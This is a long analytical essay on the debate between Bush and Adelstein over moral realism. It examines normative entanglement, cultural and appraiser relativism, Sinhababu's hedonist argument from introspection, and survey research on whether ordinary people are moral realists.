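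The second answer is a good reply to anyone who demands a strict definition, but Bush could accept less than that, such as examples that let him pick the idea out. The first answer doesn't quite provide these, because Bush also uses the word "wrong" without difficulty and doubts that ordinary use includes the idea of stance-independence. The third answer depends on what "rational" means. If it means pursuing one's own goals effectively, Adelstein's definition doesn't give him realism. If it means responding to stance-independent reasons, the definition uses the idea that Bush says he can't understand.

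Adelstein thinks that anti-realists who say they don't understand moral realism are missing something. He argues that if many critics of quantum mechanics didn't understand it, we would take their criticism less seriously. But a physicist can show doubters what the theory predicts and let them check, and it is hard to see what a realist could give Bush to check.

Bush and Adelstein came close to this problem when they discussed how anyone could learn about moral facts that cause nothing. Adelstein gave the example that you can't divide thirteen cakes into two equal halves. He said that the number two doesn't cause this but helps explain it, and that reasoning can discover it. Bush replied that people can explain to each other what a mathematical claim means, but that nobody can do this for irreducibly normative claims. He therefore asks "Discover what?" when a realist says that reason discovers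 moral facts.

Bush denies that there are stance-independent moral facts, and he says he wouldn't care about them if they existed. Both statements seem to require some grasp of what the facts would be, which is awkward for his position. He can probably reply that he understands "does not depend on anyone's stance" well enough, but finds the realists' further claim that such a fact gives everyone a reason unintelligible. That charge is narrower than saying that realism as a whole is meaningless, and easier to defend.

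### Normative entanglement

Bush thinks realists often get agreement by running two claims together. He calls this normative entanglement, and it was one of the topics of his conversation on Clearer Thinking. Compare these sentences:

- It is wrong to torture babies for fun.
- It is wrong to torture babies for fun, and its wrongness doesn't depend on anyone's stance.

Bush accepts the normative claim in the first sentence and rejects the metaethical claim that the second adds. If a realist says only the first sentence but uses it as a premise for realism, an anti-realist who objects will sound as if they don't object to torturing babies. Bush wrote in 2022 that this ambiguity has "a clear and perfidious rhetorical value". Adelstein replied that he had stated more precisely earlier in his essay what anti-realists are committed to.

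One LessWrong commenter thought that Bush was the one being imprecise. If wrongness depends on a stance, the commenter said, an anti-realist should say "torture is wrong according to me", because "torture is wrong" leaves the stance out. Bush replied that people say chocolate ice cream is delicious without adding "in my opinion" because everyone takes that for granted. He also argued that someone who says it will rain tomorrow isn't taking a side on how to interpret quantum mechanics. He would read a metaethical view into a moral claim only if the speaker stated one, if he knew something about the speaker's views, or if research showed what people like the speaker generally mean.

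When Bush says that torturing babies is wrong, he is expressing his own opposition to it, which can be as strong and far-reaching as a realist's. As an example, he says he wants his daughter to have a happy life long after his death, and would sacrifice his own welfare for that even though he would never see the result. He also said on Clearer Thinking that a rule like "everyone should do this" can apply to every person on earth and still be true only relative to the standards of whoever says it.

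Some of Adelstein's examples are much weaker against Bush once the second claim is explicit. The Holocaust example is a problem for error theorists, but Bush agrees that the Holocaust was wrong. To use it against him, Adelstein would have to say that its wrongness doesn't depend on any stance, and horror at the Holocaust doesn't show that a person believes this.

Other examples already mention what people think. Adelstein says that torturing infants would be wrong even if everyone approved, and that a society that pecked out infants' eyes because of a religious command would be doing something terrible even if all its members agreed. This is the precision he was referring to, but it doesn't fully remove the ambiguity. Anyone, including Bush, can imagine a society where everyone approves of torture and still condemn it by their own current standards. A realist has to mean that the torture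 would be wrong even apart from the standards of the person imagining it. Some people will still find this obvious, so the example keeps some force, but it now relies on a more abstract intuition that fewer people may share. The same is true of the dinosaur example.

Adelstein's point about moral uncertainty is somewhat stronger. He says that when people wonder whether abortion or eating meat is wrong, they are trying to discover the answer, not invent it. This is a claim about what moral thinking is like, so separating the two sentences doesn't refute it. An anti-realist can say that such people are trying to discover facts about fetuses or animals, or to work out what their own values imply. That probably explains much moral uncertainty. It doesn't explain why some people who think they know all of this still wonder whether their values are the right ones, unless they are confused, as Bush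 would presumably say.

The cases of irrational desires are the least affected, because Adelstein explicitly makes the metaethical claim that some aims are mistaken whatever the person wants.

### Cultural relativism and approved torture

In the LessWrong discussion, Adelstein said he didn't think all anti-realists were unreasonable. He described constructivism, which treats moral truths as the product of some procedure or point of view, as wrong but respectable. He was much harsher about cultural relativism, because he thought it crazy to say that torture is okay if society approves of it.

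Bush replied that relativists needn't say this. They need only say that the torture is okay by that society's standards, and everybody else can still condemn it. He distinguished agent relativists, who judge an act by the standards of the person who does it or of that person's culture, from appraiser relativists, who judge it by the standards of whoever is doing the judging. An agent relativist from a society that abhors torture has to say that torturers in a society that approves of it are acting rightly. An appraiser relativist from the same society can say that they are acting wrongly, and her view doesn't require her to tolerate them. Bush quoted the philosopher Chris Gowans, who says that appraiser relativism is the more common view.

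Adelstein answered that his objection applied to both kinds, since anyone who thinks something is right just because their society supports it will face a similar absurdity. Bush asked what the absurdity was. The best answer is to suppose that the woman lives in the society of torturers. If her own culture's standards are the ones that count, she has to say that the torture around her is right. So Adelstein has an objection to appraiser relativists who tie morality to their culture, but it fails against those who tie it to their own standards, because the woman can still condemn torture wherever she lives. Similarly, Caligula's statement that torture is good may be true by his own standards, but that doesn't make torture good by anyone else's.

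Bush said he wanted to describe relativism accurately, not defend it. On Clearer Thinking, he raised difficulties for cultural relativism. It is unclear whether a culture's standards are those of 51 percent of its members, its authorities or its laws, and which culture's standards apply to someone who has moved abroad. He thinks a relativist might have answers to such questions, but that the more complicated an answer is, the less likely ordinary speakers are to have it in mind.

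Another commenter argued that relativists can criticise each other but achieve nothing by it. If you tell someone that an act is wrong by your standards, they can reply that it's fine by theirs and carry on. A different commenter pointed out that realists have the same problem, because the person they criticise can reply that the realist is wrong about morality. His example was a utilitarian who tortures kittens for fun and has never counted their suffering. You can change his mind by pointing out what his own values imply, whether or not he thinks those values are objective. The commenter asked for a case where an argument should persuade a realist but no parallel argument should persuade an anti-realist with the same values. His opponent never gave a concrete one, so this doesn't seem to be a special problem for relativists.

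### Bush's answer on irrational desires

Adelstein argues that some desires are irrational and that only realism can explain this. Anti-realists can deny either claim. Brady thinks some anti-realists can consistently call choices based on such desires irrational, while allowing that others won't want to. *Contra Bentham's Bulldog on Moral Realism* also rejects the claim that anti-realists can't call obvious self-torture irrational. With these replies, people can keep the ordinary judgement that such choices are foolish, though the replies help least with the case of future Tuesdays.

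Judging by his forum comments, Bush instead denies that ultimate aims can be irrational at all, in keeping with his anti-realism about all norms. When a forum user suggested that anti-realists would have trouble defending their moral standards, Bush compared this to being unable to defend his favourite colour, which he doesn't think needs a defence. On this view, a person who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays has very unusual preferences but isn't mistaken to have them.

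This sounds callous, partly because of entanglement. "She isn't being irrational" can easily sound like "let her do it". Bush doesn't want anyone to be in pain, other things being equal, so he can be appalled by her choice and try to stop her, but he wouldn't say she has overlooked a reason.

Adelstein thinks this concedes too much. He argues that we all take for granted that some things aren't worth pursuing, and that we call people mentally ill for having certain aims, even when they know the facts, because we recognise that the aims are irrational. The point about illness is weak. We might call these people ill because they suffer or can't look after themselves, and neither explanation requires stance-independent reasons. The more general point is harder to answer. Many people who consider the Tuesday case think the person has got something wrong, as well as feeling sorry for them or wanting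 to step in. Bush can say that these people are mistaken, or that they are expressing their own preferences in the language of reasons, but he can't accept their judgement as they understand it.

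## Whether experience, intuition and common opinion support realism

In 2022 Adelstein also offered an argument for realism that was meant not to rely on intuition. It starts from what pleasure feels like, and he credits it to Neil Sinhababu, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore. Adelstein and Bush discussed it in their earliest recorded exchange.

### Sinhababu's argument from pleasure

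Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, begins by arguing that nearly all our moral beliefs are untrustworthy. People disagree widely about fundamental moral questions, and when two people disagree about an objective matter, at least one of them is wrong. Widespread disagreement therefore means widespread error, so the ways people form most of their moral beliefs must be unreliable. In one of his examples, from the end of the *Odyssey*, Odysseus's son Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors. Homer treats this as a minor event on the way to a happy ending.

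Sinhababu thinks one moral belief survives, the belief that pleasure is good. He thinks we can form it by phenomenal introspection, which means attending to what an experience is like and forming beliefs about it. When you look at a lemon, you can tell that your experience of yellow is bright. When you feel pleasure, he says, you can tell in the same way that the experience is good. When he occasionally doubts this, he eats or drinks something tasty and is convinced again. He considers phenomenal introspection about as reliable as sight and, like Adelstein, thinks evolution made it so. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* compares it to Galileo's telescope, whose accuracy about distant things on earth was a reason to trust it about Jupiter's moons. Sinhababu likewise takes introspection's accuracy about such things as the volume of sounds to be a reason to trust it about pleasure.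 If introspection is the only reliable source of moral beliefs, pleasure is probably the only good thing.

This matters to Adelstein because he is a utilitarian, and hedonism gives utilitarians an account of wellbeing. The argument would also help him against the egoist, because if goodness belongs to pleasure as brightness belongs to the experience of yellow, pleasure is good whoever feels it. Sinhababu then needs only the principle that an act is better, other things being equal, if it leads to better results. He allows that duties could in theory outweigh results, but he thinks we have no reliable evidence of such duties.

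Adelstein uses only half of Sinhababu's argument. He tells readers to ignore the premise that other ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable, understandably, since it would discredit his own intuitions about torture and dinosaurs. The premise wouldn't have helped against Bush anyway, because Sinhababu assumes that any moral facts must be objective. Without it, the argument shows at most that pleasure is good, not that nothing else is.

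### What the experience of pleasure can tell us

Bush's main objection was that an experience can feel good but can't contain the thesis that its goodness is stance-independent. He compared this thesis to substance dualism, the view that mind and body are two different kinds of thing. A person might infer dualism from their experiences but can't feel it. He said the idea that introspection reveals hedonism was almost "a kind of category error".

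In *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* Adelstein agreed that we don't generally learn from introspection that an experience is good independently of our minds. But he argued that pleasures we don't want still feel good, so their goodness can't depend on our desires. Similarly, he recalled that as a young child he once wanted to be cold, and the cold still felt unpleasant.

The example correctly shows that how an experience feels doesn't depend on whether you want to have it, but Bush didn't deny that. The child wanted to brave the cold and also disliked how it felt, and disliking something is a stance. When Bush calls pain bad, he is expressing that kind of dislike, so he can call the cold bad too. A better example for Adelstein would be a pain that nobody minds in any way, including the person who has it, though it is hard to say whether such a pain would still feel bad.

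The comparison with brightness has the same weakness. It may be an objective fact that an experience feels good, but a realist has to show that it is good, whatever anyone's attitude to it. Sinhababu, a naturalist, tries to connect the two by arguing that goodness is pleasure. On his view, moral feelings represent the world, and they are accurate when they resemble what they represent. Horror at a war is accurate because it is unpleasant, like the suffering the war will cause. He only states this theory in his first paper. In the later essay he argues that good things are those that should please every possible being with moral feelings, that "should" here means the pleasure would be accurate, and that only pleasure can make pleasure accurate for all of them.

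Adelstein can't easily adopt this account, because Sinhababu says that his analysis of moral concepts doesn't connect them with reasons, and Adelstein wants moral facts that give everyone reasons. If goodness just is pleasure, Bush will say that realism has become trivial. If goodness is something beyond pleasure, as non-naturalists believe, then attending to the pleasure doesn't obviously reveal it. Joe Carlsmith raises this second problem in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), arguing that direct acquaintance with our experiences doesn't give non-naturalists the access they need.

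Bush also said that nothing about enjoying his favourite food or music is distinctively moral. Adelstein answered that pleasure feels good in a way that seems to give us a reason to produce more of it, and that morality is only about what is worth promoting. This is a fair answer to the objection that the experience isn't "moral", since a stance-independent reason of any kind would refute Bush. But Adelstein had said that the argument relied on introspection, not on how things seem, and "seems to give us a reason" sounds like an ordinary intuition. The argument is therefore no longer independent of his other ones, as it was meant to be.

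They also disagreed about what introspection can reveal. Bush argued that it gives you only the experience, such as an itch, and that any belief about the itch is theorising. Adelstein replied that "hunger is uncomfortable" is a belief about the experience itself and that people form it reliably. He is right about hunger, and Bush's view of introspection is too narrow. But "hunger is worth avoiding, whatever anyone wants" is a much stronger claim than "hunger is uncomfortable".

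Adelstein had written that "we" conclude on reflection that pleasure is good and pain bad. Bush asked who "we" were, since he had reached no such conclusion in the realist's sense, and he complained that philosophers make claims about other people's minds without collecting evidence. Adelstein replied that Bush does reach it and is "just terminologically confused", because he avoids pain and does so because he finds it worth avoiding. This doesn't follow, since a baby pulls its hand away from something hot without concluding anything, and an adult can avoid pain because they hate it. If "worth avoiding" means only that Bush wants to avoid pain, he agrees, but that isn't a realist claim. Bush's report about himself is also open to question, since he had just argued that introspection may be extremely unreliable for doing philosophy. But Adelstein needs evidence that Bush has misdescribed his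 own experience, and Bush's avoidance of pain isn't evidence of that.

### Whether reflection leads to utilitarianism

In a separate argument, Adelstein reasons from moral reflection to both utilitarianism and realism. Some philosophers argue that mathematics must be real because nobody can make discoveries about something purely invented, and Adelstein argues similarly about morality. His example of a moral discovery is his view about large populations with lives barely worth living, which philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. He also thinks that when people reflect carefully on many cases, their answers keep fitting the same simple utilitarian pattern, which he wouldn't expect if people had made morality up.

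He supports this by induction, saying that every other subject has an objective truth if people start out divided on it, many believe it has one, and good arguments would bring them to agree after ideal reflection. He doesn't name any of these subjects.

The argument assumes that moral views converge. Adelstein admits that this is hugely controversial and that readers who reject most of the arguments in his 36-part series won't be persuaded. Sinhababu is an awkward ally because he accepts the consensus that hedonism is counterintuitive and doesn't claim that it is the view moral intuition best supports. His argument also requires moral disagreement to be deep, while Adelstein's requires it to disappear on reflection. They could both be right, but only if reflection can resolve deep disagreement.

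Even real convergence wouldn't require stance-independent facts. People invented chess and still discover things about it. Similarly, someone who cares about everybody's welfare and accepts a few principles for comparing populations can be horrified to discover that her own values imply the repugnant conclusion. People with similar brains might also end up with similar values after enough thought, whether or not those values match any stance-independent facts.

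Adelstein also cites psychological research as evidence that utilitarian judgements come from careful thinking. By his account, people become more utilitarian when experimenters ask them to think longer and less so under mental strain, and better reasoners were more utilitarian across eight studies. In a 2014 study, patients with damage to a brain region involved in emotional judgement were also far more utilitarian than other people. He concludes from this that emotion gets in the way of good moral reasoning, but someone could as easily conclude that these patients had lost something moral judgement needs. The research concerns which moral views people reach and how, so Bush could accept all of it and remain an anti-realist.

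### Whether training shapes intuition

Bush suspects that what seems obvious to philosophers depends partly on their philosophy. Years of study may, without their noticing, shape how they interpret their experiences. If so, a realist who appeals to how things seem is in effect citing a commitment to realism as evidence for realism.

Adelstein replied that people can reject what seems true to them. He accepts one conclusion that still seems wrong to him because the balance of how things seem supports it. This shows that he doesn't follow every intuition, but it doesn't show that the balance is free of the influence Bush describes. He could have given a better answer from his own history. The dinosaur example first convinced him of realism, so that intuition can't simply have been an effect of his already being a realist. Bush offered only a suspicion, and it applies to him too, since he also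 studied philosophy and has been arguing for anti-realism for years.

In 2025 Bush put the disagreement more simply, saying that things don't seem to him the way they do to Adelstein. If anything, it seems to him that there are no stance-independent moral facts. He doesn't accept phenomenal conservatism, and he thinks that even if it were true, an intuition would at best give the person who has it a private reason for belief. It would count for little with someone who lacked the intuition. He also sees no good way to settle conflicts between two people's intuitions.

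In his opening post, Adelstein said that people should treat intuitions only as a starting point and revise them as they learn more, and that particular mistakes don't discredit intuition in general. This is reasonable, but it does little to answer Bush, who has thought about moral realism for a long time and reports the opposite intuition.

His 2022 essay deals with disagreement more directly. He pointed out that people keep their political beliefs despite far more disagreement than there is about torturing infants, which shows that a person can keep a belief that others reject. He also thought he had independent grounds for discounting anti-realists, because they tend to hold other views he finds implausible and give moral intuitions little weight. These grounds are less independent than he suggests, since part of his dispute with Bush is about how much weight to give moral intuitions.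 His other answer was that very few people lack the intuition, which a survey could test.

### What the surveys found

In a small Twitter poll, Adelstein asked whether it would be wrong to torture infants for fun even if no one thought it was, and 82.6 percent said yes. He did not give the number of respondents, and people who answer a philosophy blogger's poll are not a random sample. The question is also open to Bush's charge of entanglement, since an anti-realist who condemns such torture by their own standards could say yes.

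Bush referred LessWrong readers to *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2019), in which Pölzler and Wright tried to avoid this kind of confusion. They explained to participants how normative and metaethical claims differ, tested their understanding, and asked them to set aside their own moral views. They surveyed 172 people and excluded 55 for reasons such as failing attention checks, finishing implausibly fast or copying explanations from Wikipedia. That left 67 people from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks and 50 students from the College of Charleston, with an average age of about 30.

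Participants answered general questions about morality. They chose among short statements of six metaethical theories and judged what morality most resembles, which metaphor best suits moral facts, and who is right when two people disagree. They also considered disagreements about particular moral claims, such as that men who violently punish their children are cruel. Anti-realist answers made up 77 percent of the total on the general questions and nearly 90 percent on the particular ones. Bush's summary is that about 75 percent favour anti-realism. This is close to the first figure, but the 77 percent is a share of answers, not of people. The most popular positions were that moral truth depends on one's culture or on the individual.

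Most of the answer options were anti-realist, as Pölzler and Wright acknowledge. The last column below gives the share of anti-realist answers expected if people chose at random.

| General question | Anti-realist answers | If chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of theory | 68% | 67% |
| What morality resembles | 79% | 67% |
| Best metaphor | 76% | 60% |
| Who is right in a disagreement | 86% | at least 75% |

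People weren't just guessing. On the metaphor question, 53 percent chose "cultural inventions" from five options. In a separate study, Pölzler and Wright also found that people mostly gave realist answers when asked the same kind of disagreement question about scientific claims. Still, the comparison makes 77 percent look less overwhelming, and the question that states the theories most directly gives the weakest result.

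The answers about some cases are so lopsided that they raise doubts about the method. Nobody gave a realist answer about a man who cheats on his wife out of boredom, and only about 2 percent did so about refusing to hire someone because of their race. Americans may be that anti-realist about adultery and racism, or many participants may have answered a different question, such as whether both sides are entitled to their opinion. Only 35 percent of the students correctly sorted all fourteen practice sentences into normative and metaethical ones at the first attempt, compared with 69 percent of the online workers. Pölzler and Wright say that their design doesn't fully rule out such confusion, or the possibility that people have no definite view.

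Bush co-wrote *Misunderstanding metaethics* (2020), about whether people understand survey questions about metaethics as researchers intend. He also conceded that Pölzler and Wright's participants were all in the United States and came from groups more likely than most to be anti-realist. Elsewhere he said, reasonably, that their study doesn't show that most people are relativists, but that it is better evidence than anecdotes and philosophers' reports about themselves. If people often misunderstand the questions, surveys can't establish that most of them are anti-realists, but realists can't claim the public's support either.

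Other research is mixed. In six studies, Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism*, found that people sounded like objectivists when both parties to a disagreement came from their own culture, and increasingly like relativists as the parties' cultures became more different. Sousa, Allard and Piazza (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, offer more support for Adelstein. They argue that when two people disagree about a harmful act that seems unjust, most people think only the one who condemns it is correct. Torturing infants is presumably such an act, so Adelstein may have chosen the kind of case where ordinary people sound most like realists. But people who apply their own standards to everyone would also say that only one side is correct.

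*Revisiting Folk Moral Realism* re-examines four earlier studies that seemed to show a tendency towards realism and concludes that they too show that people are realists about some moral issues and anti-realists about others. In *Signaling intolerance*, Moss and colleagues (2025) write that psychologists have substantially challenged the old assumption that people ordinarily see morality as objective. Adelstein said in 2022 that he was "supremely confident" that ordinary people would agree with him about torturing infants. They probably would agree with his sentence, but the research gives him much less reason to think they would mean the same thing by it.

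### Whether common opinion matters

One participant in the 2025 forum debate asked Bush why it should matter what most people think. The participant compared arguments to invitations, which people can decline if the premises don't appeal to them, and said an argument can still be good if it surprises or helps those who accept its premises.

Bush answered that realists often place the burden of proof on anti-realists by claiming that ordinary people experience morality as objective. If ordinary people don't experience it that way, realists lose this reason for placing the burden there. He also thinks that what people mean by moral words depends partly on how they think and speak, so surveys are relevant to meaning too. He wondered why Adelstein calls opposing views "crazy" if Adelstein is only reporting how things seem to him.

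Adelstein's cases may well give people who share his intuitions a reason to be realists, whatever the public thinks. But his comparison of anti-realism to doubting the external world works only if nearly everyone finds realism obvious. Surveys can't settle which view is true, because if there are stance-independent moral facts, everyone could be wrong about them. Pölzler and Wright suggest that the presumption may now favour anti-realism, but the answers of 117 Americans, which may reflect misunderstanding, are weak evidence for that.

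Adelstein also answered in 2022 that he trusts his own reflective judgement and that of qualified philosophers far more than the public's. Trusting experts more isn't inconsistent. On Clearer Thinking, Bush allowed that philosophers might be asking what a fully informed and rational speaker would say. Surveys of the public wouldn't be the obvious way to find that out, but he didn't see why philosophers with that aim would rely so heavily on claims about what ordinary people mean.

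Philosophers lean towards realism, though not overwhelmingly. The philosophy website PhilPapers surveyed its users, mainly academic philosophers, in about 2009. According to *In Evaluating Technological Risks, When and Why Should We Consult Our Emotions?*, 56.4 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism. The survey didn't distinguish between kinds of realism, so this figure includes naturalists, who don't believe in the irreducible moral facts that Adelstein defends.

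Reflection doesn't always seem to produce realists, either. In *Moral progress, knowledge and error*, Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra (2024) asked people whether objective moral progress, knowledge and error are possible. Most participants didn't think so, and the result was similar in a group of philosophers and philosophy students. That group and the PhilPapers users answered different questions, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But Adelstein can't assume that everyone trained to think about morality shares his intuitions. Where philosophers do share them, Bush will ask how much of the agreement comes from their training.
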